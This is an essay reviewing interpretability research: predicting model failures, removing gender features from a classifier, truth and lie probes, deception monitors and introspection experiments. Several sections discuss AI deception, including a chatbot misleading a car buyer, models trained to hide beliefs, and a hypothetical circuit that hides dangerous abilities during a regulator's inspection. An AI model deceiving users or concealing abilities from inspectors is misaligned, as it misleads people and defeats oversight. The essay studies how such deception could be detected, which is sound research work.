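If researchers understand how a model gets answers right, they should be able to tell when it is about to get one wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The five tasks were identifying who receives something in a story, judging whether a price is within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction that concerns Harry Potter. The researchers then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency format or the language of the names, choosing changes that made the model less accurate.

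Their best method, counterfactual simulation, estimates whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt is right. For prompts such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the researchers first use distributed alignment search on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, to locate the activity that determines whether it names the first or the second person. They then run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and copy this activity into runs on several familiar ones. If the copied activity stands for "first", the model should name the first person in each familiar prompt. The more reliably this happens, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt is right.

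Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict whether an answer is right. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe on the last token | Probe on the located activity | Counterfactual simulation |
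|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Who receives something, names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter instruction, longer prompt | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

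Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Good results on familiar prompts did not reliably predict good results on unfamiliar ones. The last-token probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions but 0.627 with the new currency format. Confidence remained competitive on the exam questions, where the researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond the multiple-choice format.

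Much of the gain came from locating the relevant activity. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the located activity and on "background" activity outside it. With names in another language, the probe on the located activity scored 0.806 and the background probe scored 0.541. But when the researchers rephrased the stories about giving, the background probe did better, scoring 0.749 against 0.665.

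Some activity in earlier layers strongly affected the output but predicted mistakes badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables located there whether or not its final answer is right. Prediction therefore depends on the choice of variable as well as its location. The researchers chose the variable using an algorithm for the task, which specifies the variable's role, such as selecting the first or second name. The prediction is the same whether or not the variable also represents a person's position in the story.

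In its basic form, the method doesn't detect misrepresentation either. Suppose the model misreads a price of 12 lira as 2 lira, and its internal variable clearly indicates that the price is below the range. Copying this activity into other runs would reliably make the model answer no, which is also its answer to the original question. The method would therefore count the wrong answer as probably right. It is better at detecting a breakdown of the usual mechanism than at detecting a false value in an intact one.

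Researchers could test whether content adds anything by comparing the located activity with activity found by a search that used no hypothesis about the task. The two would need to be the same size and affect the output equally strongly and reliably. If both predicted mistakes equally well, the gain would come from the causal role alone. In the price task, researchers could also record what the variable indicates about each price, compare this with the actual price, and check whether the disagreements predict which wrong answer the model gives. If they predicted errors that counterfactual simulation missed, that would be evidence that the content attribution is useful.

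### Removing features for gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used people's judgements about features to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could classify every training example correctly by using gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

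Marks and colleagues used two language models, Pythia with 70 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and found a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for each classifier. A person looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, then decided whether the feature was relevant to someone's profession. The person judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma to be irrelevant. Many of the irrelevant features had to do with gender. Marks and colleagues set the irrelevant features to zero, and in a further version also retrained the final part of the classifier on the same biased data.

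The table gives the percentage of biographies that each version classified correctly by profession, and the percentage for which its answer matched the person's gender. Ideally, the second figure is 50.

| Version | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
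| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Features chosen by their measured effect on gender | 88.5 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

This result is impressive because the retrained classifiers did as well as those trained on balanced data, even though the repair used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. Without retraining, the method was less impressive on Gemma, where a competing method that classifies biographies by how closely they match a set of chosen concepts reached 90.2 per cent.

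The second-last row shows that labels aren't strictly necessary. A researcher with balanced data can measure each feature's effect on the use of gender and remove those with the largest effect, without knowing what any of them responds to. On Pythia, this gave the same accuracy as choosing features by human judgement. The labels substituted for data that the researchers had chosen not to use. This is useful in practice because people often notice an unwanted signal without having examples that isolate it.

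The comparison with random features is too weak a test to show how much the judgements mattered. Removing random features changed almost nothing, so few of them can have been important to the classifier. A fairer control would remove 55 features chosen at random from the 67 in Pythia's circuit. On average, this would remove about 45 of the 55 irrelevant features and about 10 of the 12 the person wanted to keep. If the classifier still improved as much, the judgements about individual features would have contributed little.

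For Gemma, an even simpler control would be to remove the whole circuit and retrain. The person kept only three features, and retraining raised accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent, so the final classifier must have relied heavily on information outside the original circuit. Perhaps it is enough to remove whatever the biased classifier was using and retrain it on what remains. Marks and colleagues don't report either control.

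Even if the judgements prove essential, they didn't require a settled view about content. The person needed to know that a feature was active on biographies of women and promoted words associated with women. It made no difference whether the feature represented gender or pronouns, or sometimes misrepresented either. The person decided that gender was irrelevant because they understood what the classifier was for.

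### Labelled features and simpler methods

Marks and colleagues' result is one of the better ones for labelled features, but attempts to use them for other practical purposes have often been disappointing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activity worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

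Other comparisons that year had similar results. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should have favoured autoencoders, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. Adding autoencoder features to the available methods did not consistently improve results. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues used a benchmark called AxBench to compare ways of making a model write about a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and features chosen by their labels did poorly.

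A successful probe does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which steering along directions that classified text accurately did not reliably change what the model did, and another in which circuits that seemed adequate on one set of prompts proved brittle on others.

The AxBench result may be due more to the labels than to the features. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that many features with suitable labels have little effect on the related output. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. They used the same dictionary, so the gain came from choosing better features to steer.

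It is also unclear how much the autoencoders themselves contribute. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested partly random autoencoders, which came close to ordinary ones at predicting properties from a few features and did about as well at making targeted edits. Like label scores, reports of practical success therefore need to be compared with results from partly random autoencoders, and also with the simplest method that uses no features.

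These failures mostly concern tasks in which the researcher already knows what to look for. With enough examples of harmful requests, a probe can learn to distinguish them, and a dictionary of labelled features adds little. In a 2025 paper, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. The biographies example fits their argument, because a person reading the circuit could have noticed the reliance on gender without suspecting it beforehand.

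## Whether finding beliefs, goals and deception requires content

Chalmers argues that we can't tell from a list of active features what a model believes, what it wants or whether it is deceiving someone, however accurate the labels are. People often hope to learn these things by looking inside a model.

### From active concepts to attitudes

Suppose a model's features for *kill* and *humans* are both active. The model could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, so the concepts alone don't determine which proposition it represents. Adding a feature for negation wouldn't be enough, because "protect humans, don't kill them" and "kill humans, don't protect them" combine the same concepts differently.

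We can know which proposition a model represents without knowing the model's attitude towards it. Suppose a bank's model represents the proposition that a certain group is often refused loans. The model might believe this, have it as a goal, give it a probability of 30 per cent, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. The attitude matters because a model with this goal would discriminate, whereas one with the belief could help a regulator find discrimination.

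According to Chalmers, an agent tends to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true, so understanding its actions requires knowing both. Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a human-like mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

The steps from concepts to propositions and from propositions to attitudes are convincing, and they would hold even for a perfect dictionary of features. The step to action supports a weaker conclusion. Chalmers accepts that someone could in principle predict everything a system does from its algorithm and environment, and thinks such an account will often predict better than one that mentions beliefs. But people might be unable to follow it, and it wouldn't give the system's reasons. His argument is therefore about what people need in order to understand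 a system, which may be more than they need to predict it.

### A log of attitudes

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging. A logging program would take the facts about an AI system's algorithm, and about its environment where necessary, and list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a degree of belief of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or those that match a search. A better log would also show which attitudes were reasons for others.

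He expects the project to take decades, and finds something missing in each current method.

| Method | What it could add to a log | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | The activity behind one stated fact | Works on one fact at a time, and the results are fragile |
| Probes | Whether the model represents a given proposition as true | Researchers must choose the propositions and know the right answers |
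| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active concepts | How the concepts combine, and the attitude |
| Chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before answering) | Whole sentences, sometimes including goals and probabilities | The sentences may be false or leave out important attitudes |

In causal tracing, researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupt its activity on the tower's name until it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activity in one place at a time to find where this brings the answer back. Editing the layer they find can make the model place the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", though one would expect it to if it had acquired a belief about where the tower is.

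A 2024 study by Jiahai Feng and colleagues made more progress on combining concepts. They trained one probe to find people's names, another to find countries, and a third to match each name with its country. Together, the probes could distinguish a text in which Greg lives in Italy and Alice in France from one in which the countries are swapped. Chalmers regards this as suggestive, though it covers only relations that the researchers chose in advance. Neither these probes nor the other methods reliably identify goals. For example, a sycophancy feature may be active whenever a model flatters someone, but a model can flatter people without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept.

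### Early probes for truth

Researchers have tried harder to find beliefs than any other attitude. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activity while it processed 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Rome is the name of a country". Each probe learned from five topics and then sorted true statements from false ones fairly well on the sixth. The title of their paper claimed that a language model's internal state "knows when it's lying".

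In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta. Their best probes correctly classified 69 to 97 per cent of statements on topics left out of training. They then added "not" to some of the statements. The table gives the percentage that the probes classified correctly, where guessing would give about 50.

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth-last layer | Eighth-last layer |
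|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated scientific facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

A probe for belief should give opposite outputs for "the earth orbits the sun" and "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". These probes had apparently picked up something that correlated with truth only in the kind of sentence they were trained on.

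Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no list of right answers. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋, its loss is

$$(1-p_+-p_-)^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. But a probe can also achieve the lower loss by giving 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this and reported accuracies above 80 per cent on many datasets. The adjustment failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. The probes in the fourth-last layer gave an average of 0.990 to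 the positive sentences and 0.012 to the negated ones, and accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, where 50 is the lowest possible score.

More logical constraints wouldn't solve the problem. "This statement is true and commonly believed" and "this statement is false or not commonly believed" are exact opposites, so their probabilities also add up to 1. Labelled examples have a different weakness. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and among those, "true" nearly coincides with "stated in textbooks". A probe that learned the second property would do well in testing but fail on the statements where people most need it, those that textbooks get wrong or don't cover.

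Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't invest by them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore want evidence that the model itself uses what the probe finds, as Harding's criteria require.

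### Answers to the negation problem

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets of short, unambiguous statements, including negations. They also added activity along a candidate truth direction while the model processed a false statement, and checked whether the model then labelled the statement true. According to Williams and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism directly prompted these changes. Unlike the earlier probes, the interventions provided evidence that the model uses the direction.

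*Truth is Universal*, also from 2024, explains the failure on negations by two directions. Along the first, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, the difference reverses when the statements are negated. Suppose a true positive statement has the coordinates (1, 1.5) and a true negated one has (1, −1.5), with the signs reversed for false statements. A probe trained only on positive statements will tend to use both coordinates, for instance with weights of 1 and 1.5. It gives the true positive statement 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and the true negated one 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so it classifies the negated one as false. This would account for accuracy below 50 per cent. A classifier designed to use both directions correctly classified about 94 per cent of simple statements and 95 per cent of more realistic lies.

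In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects the model can be expected to know well. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of state works for different subjects, such as chemistry and geography. And the model should use it to produce its answers. They say these are matters of degree, so a state can be more or less like a belief.

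The requirements for belief are sensible, but they don't fully exclude an internal record of what people generally think. Such a record would be accurate on most subjects and fairly coherent, and a model could use it everywhere. To distinguish the model's beliefs from such a record, researchers would need to find statements that most people accept but the model has good reason to reject, then check whether the internal state marks them as true or false.

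### What a lie requires

A model that states something false hasn't necessarily lied, because a lie, on a standard definition given by Williams and colleagues, is a false assertion that the speaker doesn't believe. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, which one can do without saying anything false. For example, a chatbot could use only true statements to make a buyer believe that a car has never been in an accident when it has.

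| What the chatbot does | Believes what it says | Asserts it | Aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "no accidents" because its records are wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says "no accidents" while playing a dishonest dealer in a story the buyer requested | No | No | No |
| Says "no accidents" to make a sale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says "the engine has never needed repairs", which is true, to avoid mentioning the accident | Yes | Yes | Yes |

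A perfect truth probe would provide only the second column, so it would flag the role play along with the lie and pass the misleading truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines two problems for lie detectors, role play and spurious correlations. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived through statements that, like the one about the engine, were misleading but not false.

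Some researchers therefore train probes on deception directly. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on the activity of a model instructed to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers, but the researchers didn't consider this a robust defence.

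Results since then have been more mixed. Anthropic cites two discouraging findings from later in 2025. On Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lies, detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another. Lewis Smith and colleagues argued that strategic deception is very hard to tell from a reflexive response. Detectors may fail partly because researchers often train them on lies written for the model instead of lies it produced itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception.

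The UK's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors: a judge that reads the model's chain of thought, a detector that uses the probabilities the model gave to its words, and two probes on the model's internal activity. When 31 open models were given prompts that induced them to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The two probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on 13 models that researchers had trained to hide a belief.

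How AISI chose the 13 models matters as much as the scores. Many earlier models trained to lie may not have had the hidden belief that testers assumed. If a model has learned to give a false answer and no longer represents the true one, a lie detector should not flag it. AISI therefore checked for each belief in the model's chain of thought and on tasks it wasn't trained on. This check is imperfect because a chain of thought can be unfaithful, but it shows that researchers need some evidence about belief to find out whether a lie detector works.

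### Monitoring without any claim about content

Someone who wants a safe product may not care whether a model lies in the strict sense. They could record the model's activity on a large set of trusted conversations, measure how far its activity in a new conversation departs from that record, and send unusual cases to a person. The Alignment Research Center hopes to do something similar with its formal explanations. They could also collect outputs that people judged harmful, train a probe to predict them, and block an answer when the probe's score is high. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests worked without anyone having to decide whether the probe had found a representation of harm.

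This argument is strong for monitors of familiar and recognisable harms, because adding a claim about belief wouldn't make them more accurate. Williams and colleagues also mention a definition on which a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers in situations where users predictably misunderstand them. This definition doesn't refer to internal states, so a regulator could apply it by studying conversations and users alone.

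But training a probe on outputs requires people to label the outputs correctly, and they label a successful deception as harmless. The probe would then learn to classify it as harmless too. Similarly, a monitor for unusual activity can miss deception if the model already misled people in the trusted conversations, because misleading them is then part of its normal activity.

Such a monitor would also group together cases that call for different responses. A rare language, an odd piece of fiction and a plan to hide something could all produce unusual activity. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, and the monitor flags all 100 along with 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers then receive about 10,100 conversations, of which about one in 101 is deceptive. To sort them, the reviewers have to ask what the model took to be true and what it was trying to achieve.

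Williams and colleagues describe three circuits that withhold information. The first conceals dangerous abilities when it detects a regulator's inspection, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third responds to symptoms such as sharp chest pain by directing the user to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A monitor that responded to suppressed information would flag all three, but a developer should remove only the first.

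A structuralist can answer that experiments could separate these cases without using the words "belief" or "intention". Researchers could tell the model that the buyer will see the car's full history anyway. If it then stops steering the conversation towards the engine, its earlier answer probably depended on how likely it was to mislead the buyer. This is a good test, but researchers would design it by asking what the model is trying to get the buyer to believe. As with Shea's theory, the remaining disagreement is mostly about which words to use.

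### Asking the model

Asking a model what it is thinking would be the easiest way to keep a thought log, but Levinstein and Herrmann warn that its answer can fit its training without depending on any internal state. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether models' reports about themselves ever depend on their internal states. He subtracted a model's activity on neutral prompts from its activity on prompts about something, such as bread, and added the resulting direction to the model's activity in another conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

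The models sometimes detected the injection and occasionally named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lindsey hoped to establish that the reports were accurate and depended on the internal state, that the model hadn't just inferred them from its own earlier text, and that it represented the state as its own.

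Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4 to 54 per cent of injections, counting only coherent answers, and Llama detected 4 to 32 per cent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither reported a thought in any of 80 trials without an injection.

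Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 75 per cent of these cases it said "apple". When they guessed wrong, both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect their mistakes to be related to the right answer, such as "cake" for "bread".

Further experiments distinguished detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it, correct naming improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15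 to 43 words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models noticed something unusual, and that the correct names came from steering, which makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept. The Golden Gate version of Claude also talked about the bridge, but that didn't show it had examined its own activity.

Even the evidence that Qwen notices injections needs care. At one setting, Qwen also said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where Qwen reported injections clearly more often for itself than for another model. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this gap as evidence of direct access to the altered state rather than inference.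 They became less confident when they found that a longer prompt about Qwen itself also lowered its detection rate.

The experiments used artificial injections, so they don't show that a model can never report the content of an ordinary belief. Another 2026 study, by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found that a model's stored activity still carries information about which concept researchers injected earlier. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the model may carry this information without being able to recognise it as an injected thought. For now, a model's report that something is wrong could serve as another way to monitor for unusual activity, but its account of the thought's content shouldn't go into a log without independent evidence.

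### More than one set of attitudes

There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies an argument from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. If a system's beliefs and desires are just whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour, several incompatible sets may fit equally well. A program that moves its queen to f8 might want to win and believe that the move will win, or want to lose and believe that the move will lose. If we also reverse all its other beliefs about winning and losing, every move fits both interpretations. According to the abstract, assuming that the program is rational may not be enough to choose between them, in which case the log would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that one must either reject this view of beliefs and desires or justify much stricter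 constraints on interpretation.

Chalmers's logging program can use the system's activations, weights and training history as well as its behaviour. If training rewarded the chess program for winning, and it chooses moves by an internal score that is high in positions from which it usually wins, it is hard to maintain that it wants to lose. This evidence rules out the most extreme alternatives, but probably not all of them, since different algorithms can fit the same network, and Chalmers says that use-based theories of content often leave some content undetermined.

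How much this matters depends on whether the remaining interpretations imply different behavior. If one implies that a model will hide its abilities from an inspector and another implies that it won't, researchers can set up an inspection and see. If the interpretations imply the same behavior in every situation, a safety team can use any of them.

### The queen that comes out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because it told opponents they could expect to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program represented that idea. If a model's goal can also be unrepresented, researchers could examine every representation in the model and still not find it.

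Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could come to move its queen out too early. The program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rule favours aggressive moves, which are rare at the start of a game, the program will turn to the queen too soon. Or the program might be poor at controlling the centre, and good opponents might exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this case the early queen move is the opponent's goal. Finally, the program might contain an instruction to move the queen early and follow it without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

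Dennett was willing to attribute the belief in such cases. Cummins disagrees, because a belief should be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in response to evidence, and the program has no state with this content that could play either role. Cummins's distinction is useful for thought logging, because a log that recorded only contents with their own vehicles would have no entry about the queen, even though the programmer's remark predicts the program's play very well. Adding the remark to the log would require evidence from the program's games.

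The same could be true of deception. A chatbot might regularly leave people with false beliefs because it has learned to agree with them, leave out doubts and stop once they seem satisfied. None of these habits requires an internal feature that represents misleading anyone. This isn't deception on the standard definition, because no part of the system aims to cause a false belief, but people are still misled. Failing to find a deception feature is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest, and researchers also have to study its conversations.

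Chalmers can accept much of this, because he thinks a system can have beliefs and desires without being built out of them. But attributing a goal to the whole system doesn't show how to change it. To stop the early queen moves, a programmer might have to adjust the scoring rule, improve the tactics for the centre or delete an instruction, and could learn which only from a description of how the program works.
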